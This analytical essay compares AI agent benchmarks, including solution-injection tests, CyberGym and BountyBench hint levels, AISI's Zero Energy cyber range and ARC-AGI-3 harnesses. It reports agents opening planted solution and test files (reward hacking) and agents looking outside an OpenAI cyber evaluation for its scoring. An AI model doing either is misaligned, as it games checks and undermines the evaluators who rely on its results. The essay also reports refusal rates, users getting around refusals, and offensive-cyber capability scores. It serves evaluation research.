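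Roth and colleagues count opening the files as *reward hacking*, which means passing a task's checks in a way that defeats its purpose. The April team counts much the same behaviour as curiosity. The right label depends on what the task's author would have wanted, which isn't clear from the Terminal-Bench instructions.

GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell to 0% when one sentence added to the prompt told it not to access files containing solutions or tests. A vaguer warning about unintended ways of solving the task left it at 15.9% and raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate to 59.8%. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a set of machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts, judges classed 57.1% of submitted solutions as reward hacking, and a prompt that stressed valid results reduced this by only 6.2 points.

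How often a model interacts with an injected solution also depends on the environment. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) hid answer files in text games. The share of runs in which a model opened one ranged from 0% for GPT-5.4 to 56% for Grok 4.1 Fast. gpt-oss-120b opened one in 11% of runs, far below its interaction rate on Terminal-Bench. A rate measured in one environment is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in another.

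### Task2Quiz: when finding is the problem

Another experiment appears to support the opposite conclusion. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduced Task2Quiz, which tests what agents learn about an environment while working in it. Agents first carry out tasks, such as fetching an object from a locked room, in 30 text-adventure worlds. They then answer questions about where things are, how the rooms connect, which key fits which lock, and whether a box is locked.

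GPT-5.1 completed 68.8% of the tasks but answered only 50.2% of the questions correctly. It did best on questions about where objects were (62.5%) and worst on questions about hidden properties (35.9%), such as whether a box is locked, which an agent can learn only by trying to open the box. Liu and colleagues conclude that too little exploration limits agents more than poor recall does.

That conclusion is plausible, but the quiz supports it only indirectly. If an agent never had the chance to observe a fact, the correct answer is that the question can't be answered. An agent that explores little can therefore score well by admitting what it doesn't know. This may partly explain why Qwen3-32B completed only 34.4% of the tasks but scored 58.6% on the quiz, higher than GPT-5.1.

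In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured the two steps more directly, with newer models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In one example, an agent must check that a charge is a duplicate and still eligible before refunding it. On tasks that called for a single action, agents that acted did so before establishing all the required facts in 37% to 67% of runs. When they established the facts first, they succeeded 93% to 100% of the time in nine of ten combinations of model and harness. Runs with complete evidence may have been easier, but such a large difference suggests that gathering the facts was the main difficulty.

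These results and those of the April experiment can both be right, because the two tests make different steps easy. In solution injection, the researchers put the file where the agent can hardly miss it, so most failures must happen after the agent has seen it. The agent still has to recognise, without being told, that it needs the file. In Task2Quiz, the agent answers direct questions about each fact, so it doesn't have to recognise that the fact matters. But it may never have seen the fact, which could have been inside a box that no task required it to open.

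The word "discovery" also makes the results seem to conflict more than they do. An agent that sees `solution.sh` in a list and never opens it has failed to investigate, much like one that walks past a closed box. Neither agent has the contents, but the first had a strong clue that they would help.

### ACCORD: telling agents to look before they act

Both kinds of failure occur in ordinary tasks, without planted solutions. For *ACCORD*, Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined 30 failed runs by GPT-5-mini on AppWorld and 30 on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. They separated failures in which the agent never obtained a needed fact from those in which it had the fact and overlooked it:

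| Benchmark | Never obtained | Overlooked | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| ALFWorld | 8 | 20 | 2 |

In one AppWorld run, the user asked the agent to delete a payment card from all the apps. The agent deleted it from one and never checked the others.

The ALFWorld figure for overlooked facts is probably too high. The script that sorted the runs counted a failure as "overlooked" if the agent had seen the right object but not finished the task. An agent could also fail this way because it ran out of steps.

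Jiang and colleagues then tested two additions to the prompt. One told the agent to survey the environment before changing anything. The other told it to inspect actual contents instead of assuming what they were. The full ACCORD system uses both, and adds a second agent that checks each proposed change against the environment before it goes ahead. The table shows GPT-5-mini's success rates on AppWorld's two test sets:

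| Set-up | Normal tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No addition | 63.7% | 42.0% |
| Survey first | 61.9% | – |
| Inspect contents | 69.6% | 54.2% |
| Both instructions | 72.0% | 60.4% |
| Full ACCORD | 78.0% | 62.6% |

Surveying first showed no benefit by itself. The score dropped 1.8 points, but that is only three of the 168 normal tasks and could be chance. Jiang and colleagues suggest that an early survey can't target facts the agent doesn't yet know it will need, and that the agent may find useful facts many steps before they matter. The instruction to inspect contents worked better, much as the instruction to investigate every file did on Terminal-Bench.

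Asking the agent to criticise its own proposed actions, without checking them against the environment, lowered its score on the normal tasks to 60.1%. ACCORD's second agent, which can look things up before it approves or rejects an action, added six points to the score that the two instructions achieved on those tasks. On the harder tasks, the instructions alone produced 18.4 of the 20.6 points that the full system gained.

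## CyberGym: four levels of help with the same software flaw

ACCORD's instructions changed how agents looked for facts but didn't give them any facts. CyberGym, a security benchmark from UC Berkeley, can present the same software flaw at four levels, each giving the agent more information than the one before.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,507 flaws from 188 widely used projects, such as the video tool FFmpeg. All are memory errors that developers have since repaired. The agent gets the code from before the repair and must write a *proof of concept*, an input that triggers the flaw and crashes the program. Security teams use such inputs to confirm that a reported flaw is real.

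At every level, the grader runs the agent's input on the old and repaired versions of the program. The old version must crash and the repaired one must not.

### What each level supplies

| Level | What the agent gets | Situation it resembles | GPT-4.1's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The old code | Looking for unknown flaws | 3.5% |
| 1 | Also a short description of the flaw | Reading a public security notice | 9.4% |
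| 2 | Also a trace of the crash | Reading a complete bug report | Well above level 1 |
| 3 | Also the fix and the repaired code | Studying a newly published repair | Well above level 1 |

At level 1, GPT-4.1 running in OpenHands, a general harness for coding agents, reproduced 141 of the 1,507 flaws. Wang and colleagues plot its rates for levels 2 and 3 and describe both as greatly improved over level 1.

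The median description at level 1 is only 24 words long, but it usually gives the flaw's type, cause and approximate location. This can save the agent a lot of searching, since the median project has 1,117 files and about 387,000 lines of code. Wang and colleagues dropped flaws if the developers' notes were too vague to provide these details. In one successful run, the description named the faulty function, and the agent began by searching the code for keywords from the description. Level 1 therefore mostly tests whether an agent can understand a flaw that someone else has found and build an input that reaches it. According to earlier research cited in the paper, this takes human experts about five hours.

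The crash trace at level 2 lists the functions, files and line numbers involved in the crash, so the agent has even less code to search. At level 3, the agent also sees the developers' fix, which usually changes about seven lines in one file. Level 3 matches a real situation that arises whenever developers publish a fix and some users are slow to install it.

An agent that knows where the flaw is can still fail to trigger it. At level 1, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 each succeeded only about 10% of the time on tasks whose reference input was longer than 100 bytes. About two-thirds of the tasks have inputs that long.

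CyberGym is environment-driven at every level, because the agent always has to read the code. But a good enough model could work out most of a flaw's description from the code, whereas it could not infer the busy times in the first section's calendars. So better reasoning alone could narrow the gap between levels 0 and 1.

### Which flaw counts

The Level 0 score is a poor measure of an agent's ability to find unknown flaws. A large program may have several flaws, but the grader accepts only one, and the agent isn't told which. If the agent finds a different one, its input will probably crash the repaired version too, which counts as a failure.

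The agents also found other flaws. Across all the experiments, 759 of their inputs crashed a repaired version of a program, and the benchmark scored these inputs as failures. Wang and colleagues checked them on the latest versions of the programs and found nine flaws that nobody had reported.

CyberGym measured discovery by running agents on 431 current projects without giving them a particular flaw to find, then checking the crashes by hand. GPT-4.1 found seven previously unknown flaws and GPT-5 found 22. These counts can't be converted into success rates because nobody knows how many flaws the projects contained.

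Memory may also affect the levels differently, because a description could help a model recall a flaw it has read about. At level 1, GPT-4.1 succeeded on 9.7% of the flaws published before its training data ends and 5.6% (eight of 142) of those published after. The description hardly helped on the newer flaws, since GPT-4.1 succeeded on five of them at level 0. However, the drop from 9.7% to 5.6% may be chance (p = 0.13), and three other models did slightly better on the newer flaws at level 1, which is some evidence against an effect of memory.

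### Bug bounties with graded hints

Many organisations pay *bug bounties* to outsiders who report flaws in their software. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from 40 reports that earned between $10 and $30,485 each. One was for a flaw in the AI development platform Lunary that let a user delete another user's project, because the code didn't check who was allowed to.

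BountyBench also has four grades of information. The agent gets no information about the flaw, its general category (here, a kind of "authorization bypass"), the category and the report's title, or the whole report. The table shows the two extremes, with up to three attempts per task:

| Agent | No information | Whole report |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| Codex with o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% |
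| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 57.5% |
| Simple harness with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% |
| Simple harness with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 40.0% |
| Simple harness with DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% |
| Simple harness with GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 55.0% |
| Simple harness with o3 | 0.0% | 37.5% |

Without information, Codex with o3 came first and GPT-4.1 tied for last, but with the whole report GPT-4.1 came third and Codex fourth. The order in the first column is uncertain because 12.5% is only five of the 40 tasks and 5% is two.

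More information helps a great deal in both benchmarks, but the sizes of these gaps aren't comparable with CyberGym's. BountyBench agents that get the whole report also get a program that specifies what their attack must achieve, and any details they need, such as the ID of the project to delete. The success test also changes, while CyberGym's stays fixed. Without information, a BountyBench agent can pass by exploiting any flaw the researchers have recorded for that version of the software, but with the report it has to exploit a particular one.

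At the intermediate levels, even a vague hint can help. Telling agents the category of the flaw raised the combined value of the bounties they earned from $9,700 to $18,705. A few large bounties can make up most of these totals, so the number of flaws found may not have doubled.

This hint is also unusually easy to get, because someone who knew nothing about the flaw could run the agent once for each of the fewer than 1,000 categories. Zhang and colleagues compare this to using more computing power. A score without the hint may therefore underestimate what an attacker with a large budget could do.

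### Scores that need a label

The best results in the 2025 CyberGym paper were 17.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 on all the tasks and 22.0% for GPT-5 on a random sample of 300. Both are level 1 scores, so they don't measure how many of a program's flaws a model can find by itself or how often it fails when given the fix. Readers who aren't told the level could mistake the scores for either of these.

A level number is ambiguous without the benchmark's name. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) adopted CyberGym's graded information but defined the levels differently. In its website tests, Level-0 gives the agent only the site's address, Level-1 adds the pages that contain flaws, and Level-2 adds the type of each flaw. An agent at Level-1 therefore knows where to look but not what is wrong, whereas CyberGym's level 1 gives it some idea of both.

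Models have improved greatly since 2025, but nobody seems to have published results at all four CyberGym levels for the leading models of late 2026. Other security tests give some idea of how much the information given to a model still matters. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which according to SecurityWeek tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. That task is closer to CyberGym's level 1 than to level 0, although a working attack requires more than a crash.

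Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers the harder case, where the model must find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite". On a separate set of 22 well-scoped tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved 20 at least once.

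The age of the flaws also matters. When OpenAI rebuilt ExploitBench with flaws from the previous three months, GPT-6 Astra scored only 39.0%, 61 points lower than on the original version. The older flaws may have appeared in the model's training data, or the newer ones may be harder to exploit. The label "known flaw supplied" would not explain the difference, because both versions use known flaws.

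Agents may also look for information that the test didn't supply. Some have found answers this way during web tests. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation looking outside the test for information about its scoring.

### Choosing a level for a safety decision

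AI companies use security tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. OpenAI gives its highest cyber rating, "Critical", to a model that can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target from only a high-level goal. Both conditions limit what the model may be told. A high score at level 1 wouldn't show that a model meets either condition, because someone else has already found the flaw.

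But a low score at level 0 doesn't mean a model is safe to release, because attackers can read published reports too. In BountyBench, GPT-4.1 exploited none of the 40 flaws without information and 22 of them with the whole report. The second result shows that the model could help an attacker who has a report, but not that it could find such flaws unaided. The zero is also imprecise, since a model with a true success rate of 9% could plausibly fail all 40 tasks.

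The right level depends on what the likely user would know. For an organisation deciding how quickly to install security updates, level 3 is probably the most useful, because publishing a repair gives everyone the information that level 3 supplies. For a company deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised, level 0 is more relevant, preferably with a grader that accepts any real flaw.

Low scores don't always come from a lack of skill or information. In CyberGym, o4-mini reproduced only about 2.5% of the flaws, partly because it often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, which ended the run. In BountyBench, Codex with o3 refused for safety reasons 14.1% of the time. A user who can get around the refusals would get more out of the model than its score suggests.

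### Zero Energy and its setup error

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) avoids this problem in some of its tests by switching off models' safeguards. It tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that they try to break into. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for its hardest range, a simulated company network. This range has stronger security than the one Claude Mythos Preview defeated in April, when it became the first model to do so.

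Each CyberGym task has a known flaw and a reference solution. Zero Energy has no deliberately planted way in, and AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that its design went through a security review. The models had to find their own way in, which makes the test similar to CyberGym's level 0, but its criterion for success is fairer because any route counts.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is probably at least 74%, the lower end of a 95% interval based on 12 successes in 12 runs. All the runs used the same network, so they give much less information about how the model would do on others.

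A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) calls this a head start. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that its ranges begin just after an attacker has got into the network, so models always start with some access. The extra access has much the same effect as an extra hint in CyberGym, because it can remove a step the model would otherwise have had to work out.

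The results therefore don't show how often the models would have succeeded from the intended starting point. The extra access might have saved them a few minutes, or it might have made possible a solution they couldn't otherwise have reached. Rerunning the test without the error would settle the question.

The comparison between models is more robust. If GPT-5.6 Sol's runs had the same error, the extra access wasn't enough by itself, and the newer models must have been much better at using it. The results also still show that a model can break into a reviewed network by a route nobody planned, but only if the attacker starts with that much access. Real intruders sometimes have that much access because companies make setup errors too.

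The lack of defenders is probably a more important limitation for judging the danger to a real company. No security team was watching the network, and GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, which might have given a team time to notice and respond. Disabling the safeguards made the test a better measure of what the model can do, but a worse measure of what someone could get the public version to do.

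The result has already influenced official advice. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now. That advice seems reasonable despite the setup error, since the models are improving quickly and waiting for a cleaner test could be risky.

### Realism in tests of safe behaviour

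CyberGym and Zero Energy test what agents can do, while other benchmarks test whether agents behave safely, for example by refusing harmful requests or ignoring malicious instructions hidden in a web page. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) reviewed 40 of these safety benchmarks in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* and classified them by features such as how realistic their environments are. They conclude that this realism "systematically shapes reported safety". Most of their evidence comes from comparing published benchmarks, which also differ in their tasks and scoring, so it is weaker than evidence from an experiment that changed only the realism.

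Li and colleagues also ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks to see whether the rankings agreed. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings and would average 0.25 for four random ones. The result was 0.10, so there was no sign that a model ranked as safe on one benchmark would rank as safe on another. Differences in realism may be one reason. Another may be that the four benchmarks cover three kinds of risk, and a model that ignores hidden instructions may still carry out a harmful request from its user.

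The results of a safety test could also depend on where it puts the malicious instructions. If they are on a web page included in the prompt, every agent sees them. If the agent has to find the page, one that browses badly may never reach it and will look safe. A more capable agent could then get a worse safety score simply because it read more pages.

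## ARC-AGI-3 and ScrambleToolBench: rules the agent must find out by acting

An agent at CyberGym's level 0 knows that it has to crash the program, but not where the flaw is. In ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 135 small video games, the agent doesn't know what counts as winning. No document explains the game and there is nobody to ask, so the agent has to learn both the rules and the goal by acting and seeing what happens.

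### From given examples to chosen experiments

ARC-AGI-3 is the third test in a series from the ARC Prize Foundation. In the first two, which are prompt-driven, models get all of a puzzle's examples in the prompt and answer without tools. An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, keeps the format but requires more steps of reasoning, and people need about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds.

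The puzzle's author carefully chooses the examples in the prompt so that they contain everything a solver needs to infer the unstated rule. Suppose the rule is to recolour the largest shape, and in one example the largest shape is also the leftmost. From that example alone, a solver can't tell whether size or position matters, so the author adds another in which the largest shape is on the right.

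In ARC-AGI-3, the agent has to produce that second example itself. It has to notice that two explanations fit what it has seen, think of an action whose result would differ between them, and use a move to try it. It also has to guess which outcome the game rewards.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report, describes games in which the agent sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours on each turn and takes one action. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. At launch, the system prompt explained how to reply, but its only information about the game was "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

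Because so much is hidden, a game could easily depend on something no player can find out, like the facts in the first section that appeared only in the grader. To prevent this, the foundation had ten members of the public try each game without instructions and kept only the games that at least two of them finished. It also aimed for levels that random play wins less than once in 10,000 tries, although random play can win the easy opening levels more often. P(success | not found) should therefore be close to zero.

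The new format was partly a response to contamination. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the model correctly translated the numbers in the grids into colours in its reasoning, such as 3 into green, although the prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or give any colours. The model had probably learned the colour code from ARC puzzles in its training data. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation keeps 110 of the 135 games private and designed them to differ from the 25 public ones.

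### A game with a bucket and paint

In the public game cd82, the player has a bucket, some paint and a target pattern in the top left of the screen. One key rotates the bucket and another dips it. The bucket's position decides which side gets the paint, so the player has to rotate it, dip it, and repeat until the result matches the target.

A player who doesn't know the rules might start by pressing each key once. This would show that one key rotates the bucket and another adds paint, but not that the two are connected. Rotating the bucket and dipping it again would show that a different side changes colour. The player still has to guess that the pattern in the corner is the goal, and can confirm this only when the level ends.

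ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 replays from the two models. In the most common failure, the model saw what an action did but didn't work out the rule behind it. In one game, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 had learned by its fourth move that one key rotated a bucket and by its sixth that another applied paint, but it never combined the two into a plan and scored 0%. GPT-5.5 took the same game for a sand simulation or a colour-filling puzzle.

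This makes the identity from the first section harder to apply, because whether Opus 4.7 had found the facts depends on what "found" means. It had seen what each key does but did not know how to use the bucket.

Winning a level doesn't prove that a model has worked out the game's rules either. In another game, ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing shapes into place, but the model kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

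### Counting actions against people

ARC-AGI-3 scores how efficiently an agent plays, not just whether it wins. For each level the agent completes, the score is

S = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is roughly the median number among the people who completed that level. An upper limit stops an unusually quick solution from counting for much more than a human one. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the agent can think for as long as it likes.

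Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose an agent completes the first three levels and takes twice as many actions as the human baseline on each. Every completed level scores (1/2)², or 0.25, so the score for the game is

(1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25 / 15 = 0.10

or 10%, although the agent completed 60% of the levels.

A score of 100% is also higher than a typical person would get. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people finished each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average human tester would score 48%.

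### From under 1% to 100%

At launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.40%, GPT-5.4 with 0.20% and Grok 4.20 with 0.10%. By November, three companies had models above 97%. These are some of the results that ARC Prize lists for both tests, with Claude Opus 5 at its "high" reasoning setting, as given in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026):

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
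|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 88.3% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | September | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 95.8% | 100.0% |

The difference between the two columns doesn't reliably measure how much harder the test becomes when an agent has to explore. By that measure, hiding the rules would have made the test easier for GPT-6.2.

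Subtracting an ARC-AGI-3 score from an ARC-AGI-2 score isn't meaningful because the percentages measure different things. An ARC-AGI-2 score is the share of puzzles a model solves, while an ARC-AGI-3 score also depends on how many actions the model takes compared with people. Claude Opus 5's 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 could mean that it completed every level with 1.8 times as many actions as people, or that it played a few games well and made no progress in the rest. The second is more likely, since The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that models had by then solved only six of the 25 public games. The two benchmarks also use different tasks. A clean comparison would test agents on the same games with and without the rules in the prompt, but nobody seems to have published one.

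The table shows that skill at inferring rules from given examples doesn't guarantee skill at finding them through play. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small are about two points apart on ARC-AGI-2 and 70 points apart on ARC-AGI-3. Some of that gap may come from differences between harnesses, because ARC Prize's list doesn't state which harness produced each score.

### What the harness adds

At first, the official leaderboard gave every model the same short prompt, with no tools and no harness (special software built around the model). *ARC-AGI-3* argues that general intelligence means handling problems the system was not prepared for, and that a score achieved with a harness built for these games reflects the intelligence of the harness's designers as well as the model's. To show an extreme case, the foundation released a harness that replays human moves and scores 100% on every public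 game.

Researchers at Duke University built a harness that lets a model write Python code to search its record of past moves. They developed it on three public games. On a version of a different game, TR87, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

The foundation takes this as clear evidence that gains from such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. The BP35 result supports that, but the TR87 result counts against it, because TR87 wasn't among the three games the researchers had worked with. The gains seem to have carried over to some unseen games but not others.

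OpenAI objected to the standard set-up in July. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the official test, and OpenAI found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used *compaction*, which summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

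According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that harnesses made for the benchmark remain off limits, but general settings available to every customer are acceptable if the tester reports them and the cost. The headline comparison with Opus 5 is weak because GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% came from the public games and Opus 5's 30.2% from private ones. It is also unclear which set is easier, since the technical report says the public games are, while ARC Prize's current testing policy says the private ones used for the leaderboard are.

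ARC Prize now uses two harnesses and reports them separately. In the Standard harness, a model remembers only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that the model's developer designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for both:

| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
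| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

GPT-6 Astra did better with good memory and reasoning switched off than with the most reasoning and only its own notes. It was also cheaper to run with the Provider Adapter harness at every setting. With that harness at the "max" setting, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. Within the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large gain for two months. The launch scores aren't strictly comparable with either, because, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation later rewrote the system prompt to invite models to carry notes forward.

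Some harnesses supply information about the task. The replay harness contains the whole solution, so the agent has nothing left to find out from the environment. The Duke harness contains no solutions, but its designers had seen three games and knew that searching old grids with code would help. Retained reasoning, by contrast, only preserves what the agent has already worked out. Chollet's distinction therefore seems correct.

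OpenAI also has a good argument that tests should resemble real use. Its agents keep their reasoning in ChatGPT and Codex, so a test that discards it after each move measures an agent that few customers would use. Such a test also mixes exploration with note-taking. An agent that works out a rule on move 10 has lost it by move 11 unless it wrote the rule down, so a low score may reflect poor notes as much as poor exploration.

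But Provider Adapter scores also depend on the memory system, which differs between companies. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it is the same for every model, and because the foundation thinks a future general intelligence should be able to succeed with it. The Provider Adapter score is more informative for choosing an agent.

Neither harness can show whether a developer trained its model on thousands of similar games. The technical report calls such training overfitting, and the private games only partly protect against it because they have the same format as the public ones. Some of the rise to 100% could come from this kind of training.

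### Tools with meaningless names

ARC-AGI-3 hides both the goal and the effects of the controls. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) states the goal and hides only what the tools do. The agent has 28 simulated system tools and might be asked to find a backup script and report a detail from its log. The tool for reading files has a name like "fn_x9", its input is called "arg_1", and the labels in its output are equally meaningless. The agent can learn what the tools do only by trying them, whereas in τ-Knowledge it could look up its hidden tools in the bank's documents.

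An agent works through five tasks in a row, with up to 100 actions for each, and passes the episode only if it solves all five. Each model played 20 episodes per condition. In the last column below, seven of the 28 names also switched to different tools after each task.

| Model | Normal names | Meaningless names | Names also switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 90% |
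| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60% | 35% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 95% | 55% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of 15 models | 93% | 32% | 23% |

With normal names, these six models are almost tied, but removing the information those names supply separates them by up to 100 points. Part of the difference is due to persistence, since the agent can end an episode at any time and GPT-5.4 gave up in every episode it failed. Adding random tool failures and tight time limits to the switched names lowered the average to 3%.

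### The next step in the agent's own notes

When tool names are switched, an agent that remembers the old ones can use them to find a missing tool in few calls. Suppose A used to read files, B tested the network and C listed users. Now A lists users, B reads files and C tests the network. An agent trying to read a file calls A and gets a list of users. Listing users used to be C's job, so C must now do something else, and the agent tries C next. C tests the network, which used to be B's job, so the agent tries B and reads the file.

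Toh and colleagues call this *cycle tracing*. The seven names always switch in a single loop, so an agent with a complete and current list needs at most six extra calls. A task requires four tools, and the chance that at least one has moved is

1 − C(21,4) / C(28,4) = 0.71

where C(n,4) is the number of ways to choose four tools from n. The expected cost is therefore 0.71 × 6, or about 4.25 extra calls per task.

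When the names were switched, Gemini 3.1 Pro took 23.7 more actions than the five a task needs, and Claude Sonnet 5 took 31.9 more. Toh and colleagues compare these figures with the expected 4.25 extra actions and report that the models took 5.6 and 7.5 times as many as necessary. These ratios overstate the effect of the switch, because the models also wasted actions when the names stayed the same. Subtracting those wasted actions leaves 18.8 and 20.6 extra, or between four and five times the expected number.

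The models also lacked a complete list. After the first task, they had successfully used only about 21 or 22 of the 28 tools, so the chain would sometimes have led to a tool they didn't know. A more direct test looks only at whether a model called the next name in the chain within three actions of seeing that a name had changed:

| Model | Followed the chain | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.0% | 10.8% |
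| Gemini 3.1 Pro with written memory | 12.8% | 10.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 14.1% | 10.6% |

Claude Sonnet 5 did slightly better than chance (p = 0.006), but both models mostly searched by trying one name after another. In the second row, the harness put the model's own table of tools into the prompt at every step. That saved some actions but didn't lead the model to follow the chain, much as agents in the solution-injection experiments saw a useful file but didn't use it. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5's search was less repetitive, but the model was no more likely to trace the cycle.

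Success rates don't show this, because 100 actions are usually enough for an exhaustive search. Under ARC-AGI-3's formula, with 9.25 actions as the baseline instead of a human count, Gemini 3.1 Pro would score roughly 10% and Claude Sonnet 5 roughly 6%. Those scores may be too harsh, since Toh and colleagues report no human results and people might not discover cycle tracing either.

### Removing the list of possible answers

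A prompt can also help by showing what kinds of answer are possible. *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) tested this in May with 400 invented records of agents at work. A model had to identify what, if anything, went wrong in each record. In one version, the prompt listed the possible labels, such as "wrong tool" or "missed constraint". In the other, the model described the problem in its own words, and software matched the description to a label.

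With the list, eight models chose the expected label for 69% to 95% of the records. Without it, they did so for 54% to 62%, and each model's score fell by 15 to 40 percentage points. Removing the list moved GPT-5.4 Mini from seventh place to first, but its lead was too small to mean much.

Both versions are prompt-driven, since the whole record is in the prompt. The missing list describes only how the grader will classify what the agent did, not what the agent did. A model might correctly write that an agent ignored the user's deadline and still lose the point if the software assigns that answer the wrong label. Mazaheri and Mazaheri estimate that this happens in 3% to 5% of cases, but nobody has checked the estimate by hand. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote both the records and the expected labels, and people didn't check those either.

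In a second test, models had to decide what an agent should do next, such as acting, asking the user or refusing. Removing the labels lowered scores by an average of only 3.9 points for the four commercial models and 6.2 for the four open ones. But the prompt without labels still listed six types of action, such as "user_question" and "refusal_message", which correspond almost exactly to the six labels. The small drop therefore shows little about how well the models would decide without a list.
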